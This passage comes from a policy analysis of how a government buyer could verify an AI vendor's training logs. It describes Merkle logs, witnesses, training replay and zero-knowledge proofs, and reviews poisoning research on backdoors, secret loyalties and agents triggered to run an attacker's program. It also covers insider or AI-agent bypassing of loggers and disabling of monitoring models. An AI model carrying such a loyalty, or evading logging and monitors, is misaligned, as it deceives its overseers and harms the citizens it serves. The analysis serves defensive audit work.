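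A root fixes the log's entries only as they stood when the agency received it. If the agency receives a root on 1 March, the vendor could still have edited the entries freely in February. A vendor that supplies its first root with the finished model has had months to edit them. The agency should ask for a root before pretraining starts, to fix the corpus, and then one every day. The roots for a 60-day run would total a few kilobytes. They would reveal how many entries the log had but not which data the vendor chose, so trade secrecy would be a poor reason to refuse.

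A dishonest vendor could still keep two logs. It might show the pensions agency one that omits an embarrassing batch of documents and show a defence ministry another that includes it. Each log would be append-only, so each customer's proofs would verify. The customers would discover the discrepancy only by comparing roots. Crosby and Wallach suggest that participants pass roots to one another, or that the operator publish each root where everyone will see the same one. For a related timestamping service, they suggest publishing in a newspaper.

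Outside parties called witnesses routinely do this comparison. Each witness keeps a record of the last root it signed for a log. When the operator presents a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs the root only if the proof is valid. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, one witness is enough to show that a log has only grown, but ruling out two versions of the log takes a quorum, a minimum number of signatures from a fixed group of witnesses.

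Suppose customers accept a root only if 10 of 15 witnesses have signed it. Two conflicting roots would need 20 signatures between them, so at least five witnesses would have to sign both. Honest witnesses would refuse to do that, so the vendor would have to corrupt at least five.

These witnesses need to be independent of one another as well as of the vendor. The same article describes 15 small devices called ArmoredWitnesses that custodians run for several public logs. One team operates the network, so transparency.dev counts it as a single reputation and wants other organisations to run their own. For government contracts, a foreign ally's cyber agency, a university and a rival vendor would make a good mix. A rival could be a witness without learning anything useful, because witnesses handle roots and proofs and never read the entries.

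### Website certificates as a precedent

Certificate Transparency has used tamper-evident logs for more than a decade. A website's certificate is a signed file that links the site to its cryptographic key. Browsers trust certificates from many companies, called certification authorities. If one of them issues a certificate for a bank's site to a criminal, the criminal can impersonate the bank. Authorities therefore submit certificates to public logs, where the bank can look for any it didn't order.

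The log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period. Browsers can reject certificates that lack timestamps, so an authority that skips the log risks selling certificates that don't work. A government buyer could similarly refuse to run any model whose training record lacks valid proofs and witnessed roots.

Laurie and colleagues admit that an operator could show different logs to different people. They leave the remedy to other work and say that, until one exists, users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. They advise websites to present timestamps from several logs, which makes it harder for a certificate authority and a log operator to hide a bad certificate together. An agency that adopted the format without adding witnesses would have the same weakness.

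Logs can also fail when their operators are honest. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures from 2016 to 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. In four cases, the operator signed inconsistent roots. Most of the failures came from poor software design, and only one came from a security compromise.

Ayer blames two of the failures on cosmic rays, which can flip a bit in a computer's memory. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, describes a log in which one bit was wrong in the hash of a single entry, when the log had more than 65 million entries. Google's monitoring and outside observers both detected the error. The operator couldn't repair the log because that would have required finding a certificate that matched the wrong hash, so Chrome retired it.

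Outsiders can catch even a small error in a tamper-evident log, but they cannot tell from a failed proof whether the cause was fraud, bad software or bad luck. A procurement contract should specify what happens after an innocent failure. For example, the vendor could close the broken log with a final signed root and start a new one while investigators compare the damaged part with backup copies.

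### A poisoned document in a perfect log

Suppose the agency holds a witnessed root dated 10 March, every later root is consistent with it, and the vendor supplies a valid inclusion proof for an entry. The agency can conclude that the vendor had logged exactly those bytes by 10 March and that nobody has altered or removed the entry since. Because "lies can also be recorded in logs" (transparency.dev), it can't conclude that the entry was true or harmless.

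For example, an attacker copies the charity's guide, adds a sentence steering widows towards one private pension firm, and posts it on a respectable-looking site. The vendor's crawler downloads the page on 3 March, and the vendor logs it that evening. From 10 March, the log protects the attacker's sentence as securely as the charity's original, and in five years the proof will still work for the altered copy.

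A tamper-evident log would preserve a false statement about a step for as long as a true one. If an engineer ran an altered filter but recorded it as version 7.4, the log would still list it as version 7.4.

An insider who planted a document can't erase it from the log afterwards without leaving a mismatch, but somebody still has to read the entries and recognise what is wrong.

Noticing a bad entry can take a long time, even with certificates, where recognising one is comparatively easy. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that an authority called Fina issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public directory service for the internet. The first dated from February 2024, and Cloudflare learned about them from outsiders about 18 months later. It found no evidence that anyone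 had misused them.

Cloudflare knew the system well because it runs certificate logs itself. Even so, "We failed three times," it said, as quoted in iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*. Its alerts missed these certificates because they named an IP address, and it also had not set up enough filtering to pick out the important alerts.

Cloudflare knew which certificates it had ordered, so it could have spotted the others by comparing lists, but nobody has a list of the pages that should be in a web crawl. The charity doesn't know about the altered copy of its guide, and the vendor has no reason to single out that copy among 10 billion documents.

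### Two systems built for machine learning

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype from Intel Labs that adapts these logs to model training and combines them with special hardware. A program running alongside the training pipeline hashes every dataset, model and settings file that goes in or comes out. The pipeline runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator can't easily interfere with and that can sign a statement of which software is running.

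After each step, the hardware's key signs an attestation listing the inputs, the operation and the outputs. It also contains the hashes of the inputs' attestations, so a verifier can trace a finished model back to its data. Atlas stores the attestations in a Merkle tree built on Rekor, an existing public log for software signatures. Before a later step uses a file, a verifier checks the signatures, the file's hash, the hardware's statement and the links to earlier attestations.

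The hardware makes some records harder to falsify. To run an altered filter and record it as version 7.4, an engineer would have to defeat the processor as well as falsify a form. But if the filter ran on poisoned text, the processor would still sign an accurate statement about the run. Atlas also compares files with "golden values", which are hashes registered as known to be good. If a dataset already contained the attacker's page when it was registered, it would pass this check, and a copy with the page removed would fail.

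Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning a model that ranks search results and BERT, an older and much smaller language model. Atlas increased training time by less than 8 per cent. Storing earlier results and checking files in parallel cut verification time by up to half compared with their unoptimised version. They call these results preliminary, and they have not yet extended Atlas to training spread over many machines or obtained full attestation from graphics chips. The pensions model would need thousands of those chips working together, so the 8 per cent figure is a poor guide to how much Atlas would slow its training.

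I find the trust assumptions more worrying than the overhead. Atlas treats cloud providers, model-sharing sites and developers as possible attackers, but it trusts whoever runs the log. Spoczynski and colleagues expect model vendors to run some of these logs themselves. An agency worried about a vendor's leadership would want someone else to run the log, or at least outside witnesses to sign its roots.

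*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) describes FG-Trac, a system that records individual samples instead of whole files. It logs when each sample entered the pipeline, whether it was used for training or testing, and which training events involved it. It also estimates how much each sample influenced the model's predictions. The developer keeps these logs and publishes only the Merkle root on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The blockchain serves as the witness. Someone who asks about a sample receives its history and proofs that connect that history to the published root.

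Chen and colleagues tested FG-Trac on an image classifier and on a model that diagnoses autism and attention deficit disorder from brain scans.

| Dataset | Samples | Time per pass without FG-Trac | Time per pass with FG-Trac | Size of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 60,000 | 9.31 seconds | 9.47 seconds | 1.2 GB |
| ABIDE (autism) | 871 | 0.53 seconds | 1.31 seconds | 1.1 GB |
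| ADHD-200 (attention deficit) | 582 | 0.28 seconds | 0.83 seconds | 0.48 GB |

Accuracy barely changed, and the recomputed roots matched the published ones in every run. The image classifier slowed by less than 2 per cent, but the brain-scan model took 2.5 to 3 times as long. Chen and colleagues attribute the longer time to logging every batch and saving the data needed for the influence estimates. An agency that only wanted to know which samples the vendor used could do without those estimates.

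Storage varied too. The photograph logs take up about 200 bytes for each time the model read an image. At that rate, logging one pass over 10 billion documents would take 2 TB, or about $40 a month at the price assumed earlier. The autism logs take up more than a megabyte per person, which would come to over 12 PB for 10 billion documents. Both totals are crude extrapolations from tiny datasets, but they suggest that the storage cost depends heavily on how much the vendor records about each sample.

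Chen and colleagues write that FG-Trac publishes roots periodically, but their step-by-step procedure does so only after the training loop has finished, so someone who followed it could edit the logs throughout the run. They also say that FG-Trac does not address operators who deliberately bypass or suppress logging before the root is public. No Merkle proof can expose that, because a document the vendor never logged has no hash in the tree and so does not affect the root.

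## Whether the log covers everything that shaped the model

An engineer at the pensions vendor wants the assistant to steer widows towards one private pension firm. After the logger has hashed the fine-tuning data, the engineer adds 250 invented letters to the folder that the training program reads, then deletes them once the model has trained on them. Every Merkle proof the agency requests will still be valid, because the letters were never in the log.

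A log is complete if it includes everything that shaped the model. Plan A in Forethought's research note, under which a company tracks all its training data, depends on the log being complete. But the vendor's own staff and software determine what goes into it.

Adding unlogged data is only one way to leave a valid log that misdescribes the model.

| Event | Log entry | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
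| An engineer adds data after the logger has run | None for the added data | Rerun that part of training |
| A supplier sells model-written letters as the work of pension experts | A valid hash with a false description | Interview the experts and inspect the supplier's records |
| Someone alters a filter but keeps its version number | The usual version number | Run the official version on the stored raw pages and compare results |
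| Someone replaces the approved weights on the vendor's servers | The hash of the approved weights | Hash the weights in use |
| Someone changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation | None, unless the vendor logs prompts | Log every version of the prompt and test the live system |

A log that stops at the end of training would miss replaced weights and changed prompts, so the contract should require entries for everything that shapes the answer a caseworker reads.

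### Who controls the logger

Whoever administers the logging program can pause it, exempt a folder or redefine what counts as training data. An ordinary engineer might need a colleague's password or a software flaw to do this, but an executive may only need to ask. Most staff would probably accept a request to keep a partner's confidential dataset out of the log.

AI agents increasingly have similar access, because they write much of the leading laboratories' code. Boris Cherny, who created the coding tool Claude Code, reported that AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025 (Banerjee and Aarne). An agent that maintains a training pipeline could break the logger by mistake, or weaken it deliberately if it had goals its developers did not intend. It might also treat a routine instruction, such as speeding up a slow run, as permission to switch off the logger.

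People could also turn the agents against the logger. Forethought's note describes a password, planted through poisoned data, that makes a model drop its safety rules and obey whatever instructions follow. An insider could use the password to make the model hack the pipeline and insert untracked data, and to disable monitoring models that might otherwise report the attack. If a vendor uses copies of one model to write its pipeline, run its logger and watch for intruders, the same password could compromise all of them at once.

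An auditor therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from the logger. The simplest is the amount of computing the vendor used.

### Comparing logged tokens with computing time

A cluster processes tokens at a fairly steady speed during pretraining, so an auditor who knows the speed and the running time can estimate how many tokens the model trained on. According to the published figures for Open-1B, the 1.6-billion-weight model from Donaghy and colleagues, 48 chips together processed about 169,400 tokens a second for 27.8 days, or 407 billion tokens in total. The log lists 400 billion. The two totals agree to within 2 per cent, so the run had no time to process a large hidden dataset as well.

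The difference of 7 billion tokens could still hold about five million documents of average length. The engineer's 250 letters, at the same length, would occupy the cluster for two seconds. The engineer could also remove 250 ordinary letters to make the totals match exactly.

The auditor must also measure the cluster's speed independently. Open-1B's developers used slow software to make every calculation exactly repeatable. With ordinary software, the same cluster processed 1.136 million tokens a second. A vendor that claimed to use the slow software but ran ordinary software could train on almost seven times as many tokens as it logged. A vendor could also train on unlogged tokens during time it reported as idle. Open-1B's run took 29.5 calendar days, including 1.7 days lost to failures and repairs, which was enough time to train on another 25 billion tokens.

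Compute accounting can therefore rule out a large secret training run, if the auditor has reliable measurements, but it can't detect a small insertion.

### Replaying parts of the run

A more sensitive check is to repeat some of the training. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) defined the Proof-of-Training-Data problem as how a developer can convince a verifier that particular data produced a particular set of weights.

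In this approach, the developer hands over a transcript containing the training data in order, the code, the settings and the checkpoints saved during the run. The verifier loads one checkpoint, trains on the data listed for the next segment, and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint. If the developer also trained on data missing from the transcript, the two sets of weights should differ.

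Let *W*₀ be the starting checkpoint, *W*₁ the developer's next checkpoint and *V* the verifier's result. The error is the distance between *V* and *W*₁, divided by the average distance that the two runs moved from *W*₀:

‖*V* − *W*₁‖ / ½(‖*V* − *W*₀‖ + ‖*W*₁ − *W*₀‖)

If both runs moved 10 units and ended 0.2 units apart, the error is 2 per cent. The verifier accepts the segment if the error falls below a threshold, which has to allow for small numerical differences between honest runs.

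Because retraining takes a lot of computation, Choi and colleagues added a less demanding test for every segment. A model predicts text it has just trained on better than similar text it has never seen, but this advantage fades as training continues. The verifier can check whether each checkpoint has the advantage on the data that supposedly came just before it. Testing 1 per cent of the data this way and checking its order would add about 1.3 per cent to the computation used in the original run, not counting any retraining.

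The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 times. The researchers then forged transcripts. One forgery joined the start of one run to the end of another, which would let a developer hide everything the second model had learned before the join. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints had no trace of the earlier data. The researchers also tried to disguise such a jump by inventing checkpoints in between, but these failed the low-compute test. That test could also flag a developer who had skipped as little as 5 per cent of the data listed for a segment.

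Hidden additions were harder to find. The test that takes little compute misses them because the verifier doesn't know what text to try. Retraining did reveal extra computer code equal to 5 per cent of a segment, about 25 million tokens, but the engineer's letters would total only about a third of a million. Choi and colleagues say their method does not address small additions and cannot yet spot inserted backdoors. A developer could also drop some of the listed data to make room for the addition. This would hide the unusually large change in weights that might otherwise lead the verifier to retrain that segment.

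The method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning either. To prevent forgery, it derives the shuffling order from hashes of the whole dataset, so changing one document changes the entire order. In reinforcement learning, most of the data doesn't exist until the model produces it. An auditor with the model's stored attempts could rerun the weight updates, but would also have to check that the recorded version of the model had produced those attempts.

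*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out the same limitation. It also suggests research on how to verify that a developer did not train a model on a given sample. The pensions agency would face this problem if the vendor said it had used nothing from the 150 suspicious websites.

### The odds of replaying the right segment

Suppose the vendor divides pretraining into 1,000 segments and logs the hash of every checkpoint before the auditor chooses which segments to rerun. If someone tampered with one segment, an auditor who reruns 10 at random has a 1 per cent chance of including it. For a 95 per cent chance, the auditor would have to rerun 950 segments, which would take almost as much compute as training the model again.

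The chance of detecting tampering rises quickly as more segments are affected. With *m* tampered segments, the chance that *n* random reruns miss all of them is roughly (1 − *m*/1,000)ⁿ for small *n*. The table gives exact results, assuming a rerun always exposes tampering in its segment.

| Segments with tampering | Chance of detection with 10 reruns | Reruns needed for 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|
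| 1 | 1% | 950 |
| 10 | 10% | 258 |
| 100 | 65% | 29 |

For the 60-day pensions run, 10 reruns would occupy the whole cluster for about 14 hours, and 950 would take 57 days. The auditor can improve on random selection by starting with segments where the weights changed unusually fast, but a small insertion may not speed up the change noticeably.

Fine-tuning takes much less compute to check than pretraining. If the vendor has 100,000 sample letters of 1,000 tokens each, that is 100 million tokens, while a single pretraining segment contains 15 billion. The auditor could rerun all of this fine-tuning with less than 1 per cent of the compute needed to rerun one pretraining segment, and so would not have to guess where the engineer added the letters. An agency with a small audit budget should spend it on checking fine-tuning first, especially since insiders can reach fine-tuning data most easily.

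### When honest reruns disagree

Even if the auditor reruns the right segment, the effect of 250 letters may be too small to distinguish from numerical noise. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the answer. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two NVIDIA chips add 65,504, 0.001, −65,504 and 0.001. The correct answer is 0.002. The A100 returns 0.0020, but the L40S returns 0 because it loses the tiny numbers when adding them together with the huge ones. Over a long training run, such differences can produce noticeably different weights.

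The auditor therefore has to tolerate some disagreement, and Badash and colleagues warn that a malicious company might hide a harmful change within that tolerance.

One solution is to make every chip calculate in the same way. *Verde* (2025) describes a software library that does this by fixing the order of operations, and Donaghy and colleagues used it to train Open-1B. An auditor can rerun any step of Open-1B's pretraining on different hardware and get bit-for-bit identical weights. Even one extra letter in the training data would almost certainly change them, so exact replay can detect the small additions that the 2023 method missed.

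The auditor still has to choose the right step or rerun all 80,957. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured, one H100 chip would take about 15 minutes to rerun a typical step and 2.4 years to rerun them all. They propose sharing the work among many independent auditors. Because they published a checkpoint every 100 steps, about 800 people with one chip each could rerun all the steps in roughly two days.

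Exact repeatability made training about five times slower. Partly for this reason, Open-1B trained on a tenth as many tokens as the similar OLMo 2 1B, and it averaged 25.4 on a set of tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B. The same slowdown would lengthen the pensions vendor's run from 60 days to 300, which few companies would accept for a commercial model.

Badash and colleagues leave the vendor's software unchanged. They used carefully chosen calculations to work out how NVIDIA's chips round and order their sums, then reproduced that behaviour on an ordinary processor. Their method, Hawkeye, exactly matched the results of large matrix multiplications in every test, across three chip designs. The vendor would lose almost no speed. Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the work in training, but an auditor would also have to reproduce the other operations and the order in which thousands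 of chips combine their results.

### Proving the calculation without showing the data

Replay requires the vendor to show its data and weights to the auditor. A zero-knowledge proof lets the vendor demonstrate that it did a calculation correctly while keeping the inputs secret.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* applies this to fine-tuning. The vendor first publishes hashes of the starting model, the dataset and the training rules. For each training step, it then proves that the examples came from that dataset and that it updated the weights according to the rules. Each proof includes hashes of the model before and after the step, so the proofs form an unbroken chain from the starting model to the finished one. If the model had trained on the engineer's unlogged letters, the vendor could not produce a valid proof for that step. The method comes close to guaranteeing that the log of fine-tuning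 is complete, but it does not cover how the starting model was trained.

The method reduces computation by training only adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, an adapter of rank 8 (a measure of its size) has 65,536 weights, while the layer has 16.8 million. Proving one step took 16.8 seconds with rank-8 adapters and 31.2 seconds with rank 16. At those speeds, 10,000 steps would take two to four days if the vendor proved them one after another. Checking the final proof took less than a fifth of a second.

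Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, found longer proving times for models with 3 billion to 13 billion weights. They also trained only adapters. Proving one step on a single training example took 122 to 249 seconds on an A100, plus 156 to 554 seconds to prepare cryptographic commitments, which fix the hidden values so that the vendor can't change them later. At that rate, one A100 would need between 11 months and two and a half years to prove a single pass over 100,000 letters. A vendor could divide the work among many chips, but the pensions model is about 77 times the size of the largest model they tested.

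*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) says that proving full training takes too much computation to be practical for models of this type. It cites a system that took 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image network with 10 million weights. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years, and the pensions model is about 100,000 times larger than that network.

Liang and colleagues address an easier problem, which is how a vendor can prove how well a finished model scores on test text. The vendor commits to the model before the auditor chooses the text. The operations the researchers measured took 41 to 131 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 billion to 13 billion weights. The proof does not involve the training data, so it can't establish that a log is complete.

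Similar proofs can show that an answer came from the approved weights, which would expose a vendor that had secretly replaced them. Liao and colleagues cite a system that does this in under 25 seconds for GPT-2, which has 117 million weights. An agency could use such proofs for spot checks, but they are too slow to run on every letter a caseworker drafts.

### Making the logger harder to bypass

No technical check covers every step from collecting the pensions model's training data to producing its answers, so the agency should also ask how the vendor prevents people from bypassing the logger.

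The vendor could route the data through the logger and have a separate team run it. The training program would accept a batch only with that team's signed receipt. The engineer's letters would have no receipt, so the engineer would have to tamper with the training program as well.

Open-1B gives some idea of how much this could slow training. Hashing the model's complete state at every step took about 6 seconds and made the cluster 22 per cent slower. Doing this every 100 steps would slow it by only about 0.3 per cent. Receipts for data should slow training even less, because the team can sign most batches before the chips need them. Researchers might lose more time when they want to use a new kind of data, since the other team would first have to adapt the logger, which could delay an experiment by days.

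Two-person approval would cover changes to the logger, filters, reward settings and released weights. Most of these changes can wait an hour, but if a run fails overnight, thousands of chips sit idle until a second person approves the fix. Ten one-hour delays during a 60-day run would lengthen training by 0.7 per cent. An emergency override would avoid the wait, but it should notify the agency automatically and require a review the next day.

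The second approver should not report to the executive who wants the change. An AI agent should not approve code written by another copy of the same model, because both copies would share any hidden loyalty the model had acquired.

An outside witness helps when an executive can overrule everyone inside the company. Signing a daily root wouldn't slow training. During training, the witness could also compare the machines' running time with the log and choose segments to replay. Rerunning 10 of 1,000 segments would take 1 per cent of the original computing, and the main cluster could keep running if the witness had other machines. Choi and colleagues suggest using an isolated cluster that both sides trust, to reduce the risk of leaking the vendor's data and weights.

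Regular checks during the run also reduce the amount of training the vendor must repeat to repair a gap. If the witness discovers on day 40 that the previous day's log is incomplete, the vendor can return to the last verified checkpoint and repeat a day or two of training. If nobody checks the log until the model is finished, the vendor may have to repeat three weeks of work and will have a strong incentive to argue that the gap doesn't matter.

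## How few poisoned samples are enough

Even a short gap in a vendor's log can leave enough data unrecorded to plant a simple backdoor in the model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in models of very different sizes with 250 documents, and the number needed did not noticeably rise with the size of the corpus. A secret loyalty probably takes more data, but how much more is unknown.

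### The 250-document result

Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data an attack needs as a share of the corpus. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned 0.1 per cent of the tokens in their main experiments. At that rate, an attacker would have to plant 15 billion tokens in the pensions vendor's corpus, or about 10 million documents of average length. Large models therefore seemed fairly safe. But Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, so they couldn't tell whether the share or the number of poisoned documents mattered.

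Souly and colleagues, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest model's corpus had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest's. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

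Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a short trigger, then random tokens. The documents were meant to train the model to write normally until it encountered the trigger and then produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. These contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

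The older results look similar when poisoned data is counted in tokens instead of as a share of the corpus. Zhang and colleagues also planted a gibberish trigger, which clearly worked once poisoned data reached 0.001 per cent of their corpus, or a million tokens, but not at 100,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues' threshold falls between those two amounts, somewhere from 168,000 to 420,000 tokens.

A "near-constant" threshold could still grow somewhat with model size. Only three counts of poisoned documents were tested, so the threshold could have risen from 110 documents for the smallest model to 240 for the largest without changing which attacks succeeded. A large increase is less likely because the models learned the backdoor at similar points in training.

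The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 samples. In each case, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned samples for the trigger to work more than 80 per cent of the time. They fitted a formula to the results, in which *n* is the size of the dataset and *k* is the number of poisoned samples:

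success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*k*)

For 80 per cent success, the formula gives 32 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000 and 37 in a dataset of 100,000. Both numbers are lower than those observed, so the formula is a better guide to the trend than to the exact count. The learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights, mattered much more than the size of the dataset. Lowering it raised the number of samples needed from 20 to 90.

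### Whether the backdoor reaches the buyer

An agency buys a model after post-training, which may weaken or remove what the model learned earlier. Souly and colleagues chose a backdoor that produces gibberish because they could measure it without post-training the model, and they did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training.

The researchers tested the language-switch backdoor by fine-tuning poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This almost eliminated the backdoor in a model with 6.9 billion weights and cut its success rate to below 30 per cent in GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, the corrective examples targeted the behaviour that the researchers had planted. A vendor that didn't know its assistant favoured a particular pension firm would have no reason to write examples correcting that bias.

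Three of the four behaviours that Zhang and colleagues planted in their models survived ordinary post-training: producing gibberish, repeating a user's private prompt, and preferring a chosen product or false claim. Obeying harmful requests after a trigger did not survive. The preference is the closest of these to a loyalty because it had no trigger and could affect anyone who asked about the product. Zhang and colleagues tested it only with poisoned data making up 0.1 per cent of the corpus.

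A later experiment found that such preferences can fade after fine-tuning on clean data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights to prefer one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.001 per cent of the tokens poisoned, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 63.7 per cent of comparisons, against 52.5 per cent for a clean model. After fine-tuning, the figures were 53.6 per cent for the poisoned model and 51.3 per cent for the clean one. Poisoning 100 times as much of the corpus left an effect of about the same size after fine-tuning.

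Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which a backdoor makes an agent issue a command that would download and run an attacker's program. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that type commands on a user's computer. The poisoned documents, about 500,000 of them, made up 0.1 per cent of the corpus. When the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, the largest agent, with 4 billion weights, issued the command for 92.7 per cent of requests in at least one of 32 attempts. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the figure was 10.5 per cent.

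Hu and colleagues tested smaller amounts only with the rare string. The agent issued the command on 1.4 per cent of requests with 2,500 documents, ten times the number in the gibberish experiment, and on 0.8 per cent with 50,000, so random variation probably explains much of the difference between such low rates. The team ran each test once. Even a 1.4 per cent rate could matter in an agent that handles millions of requests, but the result does not support using 250 documents as a general threshold for harmful behaviour in a finished model.

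The evidence on model size is also mixed. Banerjee and Aarne report that Bowen and colleagues (2024) tested 24 models and found that larger ones learned malicious behaviour faster from small amounts of poisoned data. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) gives an example in which a model with 72 billion parameters picked up backdoors much more easily than one with 1.5 billion. The models Bowen and colleagues tested had already been pretrained, so their results are only indirect evidence about poisoned web text.

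Hu and colleagues' results follow the same trend. The same poisoned documents had success rates of 13.1, 51.9 and 92.7 per cent across three models of increasing size, from 0.6 to 4 billion weights. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, larger models lost more of the planted preference during fine-tuning. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect and the largest about 14 per cent. The pensions model is about 77 times larger than the largest model Souly and colleagues trained, so applying any of these trends to it is a guess.

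### What a fixed count means for the record

If 250 documents were enough to poison the pensions model, they would make up one in 40 million of the documents in its corpus. Adding clean text would shrink that share without weakening the backdoor much. An attacker who needed 10 million documents would probably leave a visible pattern in the record, such as a group of related websites or a burst of similar pages, but one who needed only 250 could put each on a different, unrelated site.

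A log that covered 99.999 per cent of the pensions corpus would still omit 100,000 documents, or 400 times the number needed. An agency therefore can't assume a small gap is harmless.

The count includes only documents that reach the model, so an outsider would have to post many more. Graf and colleagues estimate that someone posting comments on other people's websites would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 into a corpus. The engineer who adds 250 letters directly to the fine-tuning folder loses none to filters. That number is well above the 50 to 90 samples that GPT-3.5 Turbo needed to learn a switch to German, although a lasting preference for a pension firm may be harder to teach.

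Repetition might reduce the number of documents an attacker needs. Graf and colleagues shifted their models' preferences with only 40 short texts per pair of companies, repeated many times. The pensions vendor trains on its legal and welfare collection five times, so 50 planted documents there would give the model 250 exposures. However, Souly and colleagues' result doesn't establish that repeated documents work as well as different ones.

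Even a complete record of the training data may not show the planted behaviour in readable form. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught a model a secret response to a secret prompt by poisoning less than 0.005 per cent of its training tokens. Neither the prompt nor the response appeared in the training data.

### From a trigger to a loyalty

A secret loyalty gives a model more to learn than a backdoor does, because the model has to judge for itself when it can help its principal.

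Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, compared a backdoor with a secret loyalty by fine-tuning the same model, a version of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion weights. For the backdoor, 896 samples were enough to make the model declare its love for a particular politician every time it saw a fixed phrase. For the loyalty, the model learned to encourage users with extreme views to take harmful action on the politician's behalf, while refusing similar requests that would help other politicians and behaving normally otherwise. After training on 60,237 conversations, it showed the loyalty in 69.5 per cent of the test conversations designed to bring it out. Versions with 1.5 billion and 32 billion weights did so in 70 per cent.

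The loyalty's training set contained 60,237 conversations, about 67 times the number of samples the backdoor needed, and produced a less reliable result. Lamerton and Roger attribute the gap to the complexity of the behaviour. However, the total includes conversations in which the model refuses, and the paper doesn't report how well smaller sets worked, so perhaps 20,000 conversations would have been enough.

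The number of poisoned samples needed also depends on the training method. Lamerton and Roger needed roughly ten times as many samples for their fixed phrase as were needed for the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo, although both are simple behaviours. Lamerton and Roger's comparison between a trigger and a loyalty is more informative because they trained both the same way.

For the loyalty, too, the number of poisoned samples seems to matter more than their share of the training data. Lamerton and Roger kept the number of poisoned samples the model saw at about 48,000 and added more harmless conversations. As the poisoned share fell from 12.5 to 6.25 and then 3.125 per cent, the model showed the loyalty in 61.5, 64.5 and 55.5 per cent of test conversations. The margins of error overlap, so these figures don't show a clear decline.

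At this scale, an insider could not easily hide a loyalty in the pensions vendor's fine-tuning data. Adding 60,000 conversations to a set of 100,000 letters would make it 60 per cent larger, which colleagues would probably notice before anyone read the samples. The same addition would be harder to notice at a vendor with millions of fine-tuning examples.

Even this loyalty was narrow, because the training data specified when the model should act and what it should do. One of the three attacks that most concern Forethought is a model that constantly pursues a hidden goal, without needing a password, and uses its full understanding of its situation to do so. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* treats it as an open question whether current methods can produce a model that judges for itself when and how to act for its principal, and there is no estimate of how many poisoned samples that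 would take.

### Whether pretraining poison could be enough

If poisoned web text alone could create a sophisticated loyalty, an outsider could do it without access to the company. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that such an indirect method is precise enough. A comment under *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that pretraining might teach a model about a fictional character with a secret loyalty, but that the model would still need later training to adopt the character's goal and plan towards it.

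The case for taking the threat seriously rests on Banerjee and Aarne's point that more capable models could turn a simple bias into scheming. If they are right, the poisoned data would only have to give the model a preference, because the model would already know how to plan. Zhang and colleagues found that a preference can survive post-training, though Graf and colleagues' results suggest it may be weak by then.

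A LessWrong post argues that pretraining poison could make a secret loyalty easier to install later, perhaps with fine-tuning data that looks more innocent. The poison could also weaken safety monitors built from the same base model. If so, reviewers who looked at each stage separately might dismiss both insertions, and an agency would need to be able to search the pretraining and fine-tuning records together.

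The doubters have the better evidence for now, since no experiment described here produced a scheming model by poisoning pretraining data alone. But none was designed to, and the models tested were far smaller than the ones governments buy.

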